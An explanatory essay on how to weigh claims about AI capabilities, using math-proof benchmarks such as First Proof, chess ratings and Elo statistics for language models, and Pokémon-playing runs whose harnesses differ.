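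Somebody had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test. Many of those solutions came from a large OpenAI release that month. Epoch lists the official runs separately from its own attempts with larger budgets and from outsiders' solutions. Without that separation, a reader could easily mistake 17 out of 68 for a model's score.

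The October release included the number of problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of those 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems posed, which is a remarkably high rate for unsolved research problems.

The published results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. That figure covers only the successes, and if the failed attempts cost about as much, each result really cost nearly eleven times more. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so it is harder to judge how much human guidance the others received.

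### First Proof

Nobody knows how hard an open problem is, or whether a solution is within reach. In February 2026, instead of using open problems, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research that they had already answered in about five pages or less (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). The answers had never appeared online, so no model could look them up. The team posted the answers in encrypted form and released them after giving everyone about a week to try the questions.

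The team deliberately made only one attempt per question in its own preliminary tests. The best public models proved two of the ten, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Outsiders who built networks of models that checked each other's work added one more. Five of the proofs from OpenAI's own systems and six of those from Google's appeared correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's six.

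Nobody could fully explain the gap. The companies might have had better models, better harnesses or help from mathematicians. Google reported "absolutely no human intervention." OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes more human involvement. Staff used versions of a model that was still in training, sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and asked it to expand some proofs after hearing from experts. For some problems they presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment." OpenAI also initially thought its proof of a sixth problem was probably right, but withdrew that assessment after the official commentary appeared.

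These submissions are good evidence that AI systems could help produce research-level proofs. They don't show how often a system working alone would succeed, because the questions were fixed in advance but the rules for attempting them were not. Press coverage credited AI with solving as many as eight of the ten questions, at least partially, but that count combined the companies' results, and no single system solved eight. Somebody also had to find the good proofs among what the mathematician Daniel Litt called "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage."

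The team had said from the start that the first round was not yet a benchmark, because ten questions were too few and there was no grading scheme. For the second round, in May and June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves, with one attempt and no human interaction. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 30 experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems, depending on how borderline proofs are counted. The best entrant, ProofCouncil, solved six or seven. It is a harness from two European universities that runs the same OpenAI model many times and lets it query rival models from Anthropic and Google.

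The organisers published the systems' costs, including those of failed attempts. ProofCouncil cost $951 to run on a geometry problem that no system solved, and about $3,200 overall, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The organisers had also tried the candidate problems on several other public models, and the final ten included none that those models had solved. The systems might therefore succeed more often on a mathematician's ordinary lemmas than they did on these ten problems.

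First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36 and ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. It also reports that a system built on a freely downloadable model solved none. ProofCouncil's two extra problems cost more than $900 each. The scores are still rough because there were only ten problems and one attempt at each. A system with an even chance of solving each problem would solve seven or more about one time in six.

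### A success rate for everyday research

Most users care more about how often a system finishes ordinary work than about whether it can solve a Millennium problem. For example, a company might report that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 50% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 25% in March.

This would be a proper rate claim, since it states a type of task, a period and a condition about human help. But the 50% average could hide large differences between tasks. The same agents might succeed at 80% of tasks that involve monitoring an experiment and only 20% of those that involve writing complicated code. The average would then be of little use to someone who wants an agent to write such code.

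The rate would also apply only to the tasks the company's researchers chose to delegate, and their choices could easily have changed between March and October. If they learned which jobs the agents handle well and delegated more of those, the rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. If growing confidence led them to delegate harder jobs, the doubling would understate the improvement. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, though it would be less like the work people delegate in practice.

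### Selected failures

Critics can select their examples too. In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a set of GPT-3's mistakes in everyday reasoning. In the best-known example, GPT-3 added "You are now dead" to a story in which a thirsty person with a cold pours a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, sniffs it and drinks it.

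Marcus and Davis took such answers as evidence that GPT-3 had a poor grasp of the world. But GPT-3 was built to continue text, and a story that dwells on how a drink looks and smells reads like the start of a story about a poisoning. The mistake could reflect a lack of knowledge about juice or a reasonable prediction of the genre. Researchers would have to ask the question in several other ways to find out which.

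Sampling settings can also mislead. At a temperature of zero, which removes the random draw, a model gives the same answer to a prompt every time. A contributor to the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* pointed out that if the most likely continuation of a prompt is a wrong answer, the model will then fail on every run, even if generating several answers and ranking them would almost always produce the right one. Running such a prompt a hundred times therefore provides no more evidence than running it once. The contributor also complained that critics share bad samples even more eagerly than enthusiasts share good ones.

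In a dispute over whether GPT-3 could recognize nonsense questions, both sides were partly right. Kevin Lacker, a programmer, asked GPT-3 how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and it answered "two." When other users told it to reply "Yo be real" to nonsense, it often did. GPT-3 could therefore tell many nonsense questions from sensible ones, which Lacker's test alone would have led a reader to doubt.

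Davis then tested this fix with a prompt that also allowed the answer "I don't know." GPT-3 sometimes replied "Yo be real" to meaningful questions, and it answered "I don't know" to several easy ones. Davis said he was reporting every example he had run with that prompt. His result is therefore much better evidence about reliability than a single funny answer, but it applies to only one prompt.

One failure is weak evidence of inability even when nobody has selected it. A single failure is only twice as likely from a system that can't do the task as from one that succeeds half the time. Selection weakens the evidence further, because a critic who asks 20 questions of a system that answers 90% correctly has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer to publish. Readers should be as wary of a single embarrassing result, such as ChatGPT's loss to an Atari chess program, as of a single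 success.

Branwen's argument can be pushed too far, however. If we blame every failure on the prompt, no evidence could count against a system. We can reasonably conclude that a system can't do a task after many serious and varied attempts have failed, especially attempts by people who wanted it to succeed. Even a single failure refutes the claim that a system never fails, which may be the claim that matters for a system that gives medical advice.

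### The least evidence for each claim

Announcements often combine several claims, each of which needs its own support. For example, "AI solves an open problem by itself" combines an existence claim with claims about novelty and human help. The table gives the minimum support needed for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The system has done this at least once | One success that luck can't plausibly explain and that others can check |
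| It did so without human help | The exact inputs, and a record of every point where a person chose, corrected or redirected the work |
| The result is new | A literature search by people who know the field |
| It succeeds this often | The results of all runs on a stated set of tasks, under stated conditions |
| Each success costs this much | Total spending, including failed runs, divided by the number of successes |
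| It is better than another system | Results from both on the same tasks, with the same budget and the same help |
| It sometimes fails | One failure, with the prompt and settings |
| It can't do this | Repeated failure across different prompts, settings and tools, after a serious effort to make it succeed |

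## Judging chess results by the number of games and the opponents

Comparative claims are fairly easy to test in chess, because two systems can play each other under the same rules, and tournament players have a standard way of turning scores into ratings. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If player A has the rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

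$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, two players with equal ratings should each score 50%. A player with a 100-point lead in rating should score 64%, one with a 200-point lead 76%, and one with a 400-point lead 91%. The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so a rating of 1500 can't be interpreted without knowing who else is in the pool and how the scale was set.

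Solving the formula for the difference gives an estimate from a result. A player who scores a share $s$ of the points is ahead by

$$D = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}$$

### What four games or a hundred can show

A player who wins a match 4–0 has scored 100%, for which this formula gives an infinite lead. A more useful figure is the lowest true expected score the winner could plausibly have. If we ignore draws, a player with a 40% chance in each game wins four in a row about 2.6% of the time, close to the 2.5% cut-off usually used for the lower end of a 95% interval. An expected score of 40% means a rating about 70 points below the opponent's, so the winner of a 4–0 match could be slightly weaker than the loser. Matches between equal players end 4–0 for one side or the other one time in eight.

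A score of 65 points from 100 games is less dramatic but much more informative. The best estimate of the lead is 108 Elo points. The standard error of the score is $\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.35/100}$, or 4.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 74%, which corresponds to a lead of between 40 and 185 Elo points.

This calculation also treats every game as a win or a loss. Draws make results less variable, so the true interval is usually narrower. If the 65 points came from 50 wins, 30 draws and 20 losses, the interval would be about 50 to 170.

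Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, use a more general version for a model that plays opponents of several known strengths. They look for the rating at which the model's expected total equals its actual total. The standard error of that rating is

$$SE = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i E_i(1-E_i)}}$$

where $E_i$ is the expected score in game $i$. Against opponents of equal strength, the 95% margin is about 124 points either way after 30 games. If the model is so much stronger that it scores 95%, the margin after 30 games grows to about 285 points, because a game with a nearly certain result reveals little.

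### GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct

In September 2023, Slatton (2023) announced that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess at around 1800 Elo. It beat the chess engine Stockfish at a level Slatton put at 1700 and lost respectably at the next level, which Slatton put at 2000. Slatton had earlier reported that GPT models couldn't play chess. Even when GPT-4 was given a description of the board and prompted to reason step by step, it had lost badly to an engine that looked one move ahead.

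Unlike GPT-4, which answered messages in a chat, the new model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, continued a text. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave it the record of a game so far, under a heading that named two world champions as the players, and let it write the next move. Carlini played a few dozen games against it. It made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand, although no harness was discarding illegal moves, as one had in the GPT-2 game of 2020.

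Carlini also tested the model on puzzles from the chess site Lichess and found that its strength depended on how the game had reached the position. For each puzzle, Carlini constructed a second sequence of moves, legal but absurd, that led to the same position. The model did only half as well with these. The absurd moves may have led it to predict the moves of weak players, or they may have made it lose track of the pieces. A tester who supplies only a picture of the board, or starts with nonsense moves, may therefore get much weaker play from the model.

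Mathieu Acher ran a larger test in 2023. *Debunking the Chessboard* describes hundreds of games between GPT models and engines of various strengths, with different prompts. Acher put GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at about 1750 Elo, close to Slatton's figure, but found illegal moves in 16% of games.

These findings on legality can be reconciled. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public ranking, has since recorded 118 games by the same model, in which 99.6% of its moves were legal at the first attempt. At that rate, about 15% of games with 40 moves a side would contain an illegal move by the model, which is close to Acher's figure. But at the same rate, Carlini's few thousand moves should have included at least eight illegal ones, so something in Carlini's set-up, perhaps the prompt, probably helped the model play legally.

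The effect of an error in 16% of games depends on the penalty. If a player who would otherwise score 50% against an opponent forfeits 16% of games for illegal moves, in winning and losing positions alike, the score falls to 42%. That is a drop of about 56 Elo points.

Prompts affected the estimates for chat models even more. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* noted in 2023 that many people knew ChatGPT's chess from funny videos full of illegal moves, though it could play when prompted correctly. In 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested several models and found that all of them played terribly except GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. According to Willison (2024), Dynomight then worked extensively on the prompts and got almost equally good results from GPT-4o, a chat model. One of the two most effective changes was adding just three examples of a position and a legal reply.

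### ChatGPT against the Atari

In June 2025 Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had ChatGPT play *Video Chess*, a 1979 program for the Atari 2600 games console. He ran the program in an emulator at the beginner level, where it looks only one or two moves ahead. He reported that ChatGPT "got absolutely wrecked."

According to Caruso, quoted in PC Gamer, ChatGPT had a baseline layout for identifying the pieces but confused rooks with bishops and repeatedly lost track of where the pieces were. ChatGPT's replies attributed the errors to the Atari's abstract icons, but it did no better after Caruso switched to standard chess notation.

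The number of games is unclear. We Are The Mighty's *An Atari 2600 console ‘absolutely wrecked’ an AI model* mentions multiple attempts over 90 minutes. IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* quotes ChatGPT's own summary, which describes one match in which the board was reset. Either way, the result comes from one person's session with one chatbot. It became news because it was embarrassing, and a win over a beginner-level program from 1979 would hardly have been reported.

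Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 'got absolutely wrecked' by Atari 2600 in beginner's chess match* called the loser "OpenAI's newest model" in its headline. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and OpenAI had released o3, a much better chess player, two months before the match. Futurism concluded that ChatGPT still seemed less smart at certain tasks than a console almost 50 years old.

Critics called the match a comparison of apples and oranges. The Decoder's *ChatGPT lost badly to Atari's 1979 Video Chess engine* quotes the reply that failing to retain "a basic board state from turn to turn" was very disappointing, whether one compares specialised or general AI. That complaint is fair for this chatbot, and larger tests support it. When Kolasani and colleagues gave GPT-4o 30 games against a program that picks legal moves at random, it won one, lost two and drew 27, mostly by shuffling pieces until the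 move limit. GPT-4o was a poor player in an ordinary chat format, and the Atari result was probably typical of it. There is good reason not to extend that verdict to everything GPT-4o could do, given Dynomight's better prompts, or to language models in general, given o3.

### Kaggle Game Arena

Two months later, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena, a public contest in which language models play games against each other. It opened with a chess exhibition between eight models. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, the exhibition was a knockout in which each match had up to four games and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced.

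OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, as Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports. It beat Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, then OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, and then xAI's Grok 4 in the final.

By the arithmetic above, we can't rule out from the final alone that Grok 4 was the better player. The 12 straight wins are much stronger evidence that o3 was better than its three opponents taken together, because the lower end of the 95% interval for its expected score is about 74%. They give no direct evidence about models o3 never played, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, another semi-finalist.

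Google planned to rank the models by an all-play-all tournament, not by the exhibition. Every model would play every other, with over a hundred matches per pair. Google's launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, called the exhibition matches fun and said the company had "selected a sample from the matches" for the event.

When the ranking appeared, the organisers reported "40+ matches per pairing." Their statement, quoted in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, gave no reason for the lower number. Cost or slow models would be harmless reasons. Stopping because the ranking had started to look right would be a problem, because the organisers would have chosen the sample size after seeing the results. There is no sign that they did this.

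Forty games is still a reasonable length for a match. AIcrowd's *Final Tournament Format, Scoring and Tie-Breaks*, the rules of another tournament for AI agents, sets the same number to reduce the influence of luck. For two evenly matched models, the 95% margin of error on their rating gap is about 108 rating points after 40 games, compared with 68 after 100. Each model also played seven opponents, so its overall rating was based on at least 280 games.

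The organisers estimated o3's human-equivalent rating at 1686 and Grok 4's at 1395. With a 291-point gap, o3 should score 84% against Grok 4 and, leaving out draws, win a four-game match 4–0 about half the time. The result of the final was therefore ordinary for two models this far apart, but viewers couldn't have known the size of the gap from the final alone.

By February 2026, newer models had overtaken both. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings. Google co-runs the leaderboard, which is a reason to look for outside confirmation. Google has published the harness, so others can inspect the conditions, and ChessBenchLLM also ranks Gemini models highest.

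### ChessArena and LLM Chess

Two academic benchmarks reached less favorable conclusions about models from the same period. *ChessArena* (Liu, He et al., 2026) tested 13 models in over 800 games and reported that none beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates human amateurs and plays at about the level of an average Lichess player.

However, only 44 of the games were against Maia. Liu and colleagues list four models that played it eight times each and three that played it four times each. Together, the 44 games make it very unlikely that these models would usually beat Maia. For a single model with four games, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the evidence is as weak as a 4–0 match win. A model that wins half its games would still go four games without a win about 6% of the time.

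LLM Chess, the benchmark by Kolasani and colleagues, began with an even easier opponent, one that chose its moves at random. In the first version, from 2024, no language model won any of its 30 games. Saplin, who started the project, concluded that language models "cannot actually play chess or progress towards a victory." Yet GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had been beating chess engines a year earlier. Saplin's harness used a conversation to get each move from the model and left out the earlier moves, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had played from the text of the whole game.

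Chat models' results soon improved too. In the 2025 paper, models trained to reason step by step won 45% of their games against the random mover, compared with 0.7% for the others. At one setting, o3 won all 30 of its games. Even that shows only that o3 was at least 350 rating points better than random play, so Kolasani and colleagues then tested the strongest models against Dragon, a chess engine with adjustable strength. In September 2025, Saplin reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that newer models such as GPT-5 could beat an average player on Chess.com.

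### How the rules change the verdict

All four rankings tested o3, and its ratings range from 758 to 1948.

| Test | Opponents | Help with legal moves | Scale | o3's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Chess | Dragon engine at several levels | A list on request, three attempts | Chess.com | 758 (low reasoning effort) |
| ChessBenchLLM | Engines and other models | No list, one retry | Lichess | 1334 |
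| Kaggle Game Arena | Seven other models | No tools or move validation | Estimated human rating | 1686 |
| ChessArena | Other models, Maia, random mover | No list for o3, five retries | Its own, starting at 1500 | 1948 |

Much of the spread comes from the different rating scales. *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the benchmark's website, warns that ratings from different player pools are not comparable. In ChessArena, every player starts at 1500, and the random mover ended up at 1524 and Maia-1100 at 2220. ChessBenchLLM fixes Maia-1100 at 1628, its Lichess rating. Lowering all ChessArena ratings by 592 points, so that Maia-1100 has the same rating on both scales, puts o3 at 1356, almost exactly its ChessBenchLLM rating. The agreement is partly luck, since each rating comes from fewer than 30 games, but it suggests that o3's results on the two tests are much closer than the headline ratings imply.

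On the shifted scale, the random mover would still be rated 932, compared with 400 on ChessBenchLLM. It did so well in ChessArena mainly because its opponents forfeited by breaking the rules or the required format, not because it outplayed them. More of ChessArena's games ended because a model couldn't produce a legal move (31%) than by checkmate (25%).

The number of retries therefore matters a lot. Suppose each move a model attempts has an independent 95% chance of being legal, and a game lasts 40 moves.

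| Rule | Chance of finishing the game without a forfeit |
|---|---|
| The first illegal move loses | 13% |
| The second illegal move in the game loses | 40% |
| One retry on every move | 90% |
| Two retries on every move | 99.5% |

In ChessArena, 51% of o3's replies didn't contain a move in the required format. It still finished above every other language model because the rules allowed five retries. If the first unusable reply had lost the game, o3 would have looked unable to play. In ChessBenchLLM, which used a different prompt, 99% of o3's moves were legal at the first attempt.

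Giving a model a list of legal moves can also raise its rating. In ChessArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1819 with the list and 1616 without it. DeepSeek-V3 finished slightly above the random mover with the list and slightly below it without the list, though the differences are well within the margin of error.

Kolasani and colleagues varied the conditions more systematically, running 30 games against the random mover under each. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, scored 73% in the standard set-up. When the harness put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, leaving the model only to choose a move, o4-mini scored 97%. Removing access to the list of legal moves cut Grok 3 Mini's score from 62% to 37% but raised o4-mini's to 87%. With so few games, the rise to 87% could easily be chance, though the rise to 97% probably isn't.

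Whether to count forfeits in full or allow retries depends on what the test is for. A test of whether a model can run unattended should count them in full, because a program that stops following instructions is useless for that purpose however well it plays. To measure the quality of its chess, testers should allow retries and report separately how often the model needed them.

### Models from late 2026

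ChessBenchLLM has the most recent results. ChessBenchLLM gives each model the current position, a drawing of the board and the list of moves so far. It calculates ratings with Glicko-2, a refinement of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. These were some of the ratings in November 2026:

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
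| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium effort) | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| Maia-1900, an engine that imitates stronger amateurs | 1816 | fixed | 262 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 |

The finding that language models can't beat an amateur-level engine is out of date. The entire rating interval for each of the top three models lies above the rating of Maia-1900, which is stronger than Maia-1100, the engine that no model beat in ChessArena. ChessBenchLLM's rough conversion puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 2132 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which would make it a very strong club player.

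The order of the leading models is much less certain. GPT-6 Astra is rated 129 points above Claude Fable 5.2, but the 95% margin on that difference is about 250 points. The five highest-rated language-model entries have played between one and 18 games each. Gemini 4 Carbon is rated lower at high effort than at medium effort, but the high-effort rating comes from a single loss.

Newer models do not always play better chess than older ones. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had a rating of 378 at high effort after 38 games, slightly below the random mover and more than 1,200 points below GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct from 2023. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra did far better.

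ChessBenchLLM's developer says that cost keeps the samples small, and predicts that the models would do worse against people than these ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. Games against engines that play the same way against every opponent can't test that prediction, so the ratings are better evidence of how the models do against programs than of how they would do in a human tournament.

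## Judging Pokémon runs when the surrounding software differs

A Pokémon harness can do a good part of the playing, whereas a chess harness does little more than relay moves. *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue*, two nearly identical Game Boy games from the 1990s, give the player a large map to explore and creatures to catch and train. To finish, the player must win eight badges by beating "gym leaders," cross a cave of boulder puzzles called Victory Road, and defeat a final series of opponents. Since early 2025, developers have streamed language models playing these games, and AI companies have cited the results in their announcements.

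### What the harness supplies

The models of early 2025 could barely read the screen. An anonymous developer ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on *Pokémon Red* and described the experience in *Research Notes*. In the opening bedroom, all three usually walked to the bed or a plant, confidently identified it as the staircase, and took 50 to 70 actions to find the real one by chance.

The developer added help piece by piece. An overlay coloured walls red and open ground cyan, because the models kept trying to walk through furniture. A text label showed the name of the current town, taken from the game's working memory, because without it the models made up a location and played on as if they were there. A labelling tool let them record where a door led. Another copy of the model read the recent history and offered advice when the player seemed stuck, though it sometimes repeated the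 player's mistakes.

Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, built a more elaborate harness for Gemini 2.5 Pro and describes it in *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025). Each turn, the program takes a screenshot, draws a grid over it and reads data such as the player's position from the game's memory. Gemini receives all this, along with a text map that fills in as it explores. It then either chooses a button or passes the problem to a "pathfinder," another copy of Gemini instructed to plan routes. A similar helper works on boulder puzzles. Every 25 turns, another copy critiques recent play and writes a walkthrough of what to do next, based on whatever Gemini learned about the game in training.

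Gemini was therefore relying mostly on text about the game rather than images. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a period when Zhang removed the images and Gemini played about as well without them. Credit for the puzzles is harder to assign, because the helpers used Gemini's reasoning to work out routes, but Zhang decided that boulder puzzles needed a specialist and wrote its instructions.

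Labels such as "vision-only" don't always accurately describe what a model received. Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, examined nine of the better-known open-source Pokémon harnesses. Some of those advertised as using only the screen also gave the model coordinates from the game's memory. Only one of the nine gave the model screenshots alone, and its runs ended after 100 turns because it had no way to store memories.

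### The streams of 2025

Anthropic started the contest in February 2025 with a chart showing that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges in *Red* after about 35,000 actions. Its employee David Hershey also streamed the model's play, but in that public run Claude still had only three badges after more than 200,000 actions. It repeatedly got lost in a cave called Mt. Moon, used a Pokémon's digging ability to return to the entrance, and started again, more than 100 times according to *Research Notes*.

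Zhang's stream began on March 28, 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Blue* on May 2, after 813 hours. Zhang kept developing the harness during the run, changing it as Gemini ran into difficulties. For example, Zhang added the pathfinder in mid-April, and Gemini then solved a maze where it had been stuck. Zhang reports that these changes improved Gemini's general reasoning and gave no specific hints, except for telling Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

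Zhang then did a second run without changing the harness, and it took 406.5 hours. The two runs together took 1,219.5 hours, or about 51 days, though people sometimes give 406.5 hours as the total for both.

The better harness probably helped halve the time. But the second run also used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a new prompt that told the model to act like someone who had never played the game, which may have reduced its false beliefs. Some of the difference could also be luck.

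In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3. TechRadar covered the run in *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, whose headline added that Claude, Gemini and o3 "aren't even close." The article treated these as steps taken by the game's main character, but in these runs a step usually means one decision by the model, which may include several button presses.

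*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares the harnesses that made these streams popular. The table follows that paper for Claude and GPT, and Zhang's own description from June 2025 for Gemini.

| | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information besides the screenshot | Location, walkable squares, condition of the creatures | Location, condition of the creatures, money, colours of map squares | Position, condition of the creatures, map details |
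| Help with finding the way | A tool that walks to a chosen square | A small map that the model builds | A text map that fills in automatically, and a pathfinder |
| Memory | Summaries and files of notes | A list of goals and a notepad | A summary about every 100 actions |

Karten and colleagues list a notepad for Gemini too, but in June 2025 Zhang still listed notes as a possible addition. Their entry may describe a later version, since these harnesses change often.

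Karten and colleagues concluded that nobody could fairly rank these runs. The projects reported "steps," "actions" and "turns" without shared definitions. A run of 10,000 decisions with five button presses each has as many presses as a run of 50,000 decisions with one press each. Elapsed time is also an unfair measure, because the streams paused the game while waiting for the model's response, so a slow server lengthened a run without making the play worse. Zhang had already asked viewers, "Please don't consider this a benchmark," and advised them against direct comparisons with Claude.

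The streams support existence claims, such as that Gemini 2.5 Pro could finish *Blue* with Zhang's harness. They don't show that Gemini was a better player than Claude. *Research Notes*, which describes trying both models in nearly the same harness, expresses doubt that Gemini was meaningfully better. It suggests that Gemini got further only because it could recognise a particular tree that the player has to cut down.

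### Five models in one harness

Karten and colleagues' PokéAgent Challenge gives every model the same task and, in the organisers' own tests, the same harness. Its speedrunning track uses a later game, *Pokémon Emerald*, and stops at the first gym leader. Agents that reach all 15 milestones along the route compete for the fastest time. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so slow reasoning counts against it. The organisers' harness includes a path-finding tool, a long-term memory, and helpers that handle battles, diagnose why the player is stuck and check whether it has completed an objective.

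Without a harness, the models completed almost none of the route. They wandered, repeated actions that had failed or got caught in dialogue loops. Models in general-purpose coding harnesses, such as Claude Code, also lost track of their progress, even with tools for playing the game.

With the organisers' harness, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of five models, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. The average person took 1 hour 22 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed the route, but its times ranged from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes.

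The slowest of those runs took 3.2 times as long as the fastest, with the same model, harness and task. If Sonnet's times were spread evenly over that range, a typical run would last about 13.5 hours, more than twice as long as the best. Sonnet could appear to take 2.7 times as long as Gemini 3 Flash's average if a company published only the best run, or 8.6 times as long if a critic published only the worst.

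The spread also makes the 2025 results look less decisive. o3 needed 2.8 times as many steps as GPT-5, and Gemini's first run took twice as long as its second. Both gaps are smaller than the one between two runs of Sonnet. A full game is much longer than the route to the first gym, so luck has more chance to even out, but a single obstacle can still account for much of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 112,000 of its first 230,000 steps in *Red* in one building.

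Giving every model the same harness may still favor some models over others. *Research Notes* reports that the same information had to be sent to Claude in several pieces, to Gemini as one block of text and to o3 as a separate message for the models to read it properly.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a larger effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and its organisers use a plain harness so that all models face the same conditions. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

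OpenAI obviously prefers the higher score, but the comparison used the same model on the same games, so the change in settings probably caused the difference. The lower score is useful to someone who wants to know how models do under uniform conditions, and the higher one to someone who plans to use OpenAI's recommended settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisers also ran a later model in a second harness that let it execute code. Publishing both kinds of result is better than arguing over which harness is fair.

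A harness can even reverse the ranking of two models. In *AutoHarness* (2026), the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program to check its own proposed moves. With that program, it came out ahead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of 16 two-player games. Flash arguably deserves some credit for the gain because it wrote the harness itself, but a test of the two models without harnesses would not have shown the gain.

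### Claude finishes *Red*

In May 2026, about 15 months after the stream began, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Red*. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had reached Victory Road after about 30,000 steps and stayed there for months. The cave's puzzles require the player to push boulders onto floor switches, and Opus 4.6 usually misidentified the switches as items or decoration.

Hershey changed the harness before the successful run. As Hu recounts, one new tool let Claude zoom in on part of the screen and another let it save screenshots for reference. Claude could also enter more button presses per turn, which makes its step count hard to compare with earlier ones. But Hershey had also removed some of the help in earlier versions of the harness, including a critic model and hints about what was on the screen.

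People who followed the stream noticed that Opus 4.7 could see the switches without the zoom tool, so better vision in the model itself probably mattered more to its success. Claude was also a little lucky to have thrown away an item that teaches creatures to dig. Earlier models had often dug their way out of a cave when they were confused, which undid their progress on its puzzles.

To see what would settle the question, let $Y(m,h)$ be the average progress of model $m$ in harness $h$. The total improvement splits into two parts:

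$$Y(4.7,\text{new})-Y(4.6,\text{old}) = \big[Y(4.7,\text{old})-Y(4.6,\text{old})\big] + \big[Y(4.7,\text{new})-Y(4.7,\text{old})\big]$$

The part in the left-hand brackets is due to the model, and the rest is due to the harness. Both parts contain $Y(4.7,\text{old})$, the new model's progress in the old harness, which nobody appears to have measured. Running Opus 4.6 in the new harness would also help, because a tool may be useful to one model and useless to the other. Full games take weeks, so starting every run from the same saved game at the entrance to Victory Road would save time.

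### *FireRed* from screenshots alone

In June 2026, Anthropic published a time-lapse of *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, and announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten the game "with a minimal, vision-only harness." Anthropic presented this as a sign that Fable 5 "needs less scaffolding," and said that earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with extra tools.

Read literally, this is an existence claim about one model and one game. The caption to the time-lapse also lists the help the model didn't have. Anthropic didn't define "minimal" or publish the harness, and it made no claim about the number of steps, the cost or whether the model already knew the game. The press mostly repeated Anthropic's wording. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* used the phrase "minimal, vision-only harness" and fairly contrasted it with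 the overlay that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed.

Anthropic's model wasn't the only one to do this for long. By late July, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten *FireRed* with a vision-only harness, on a public stream.

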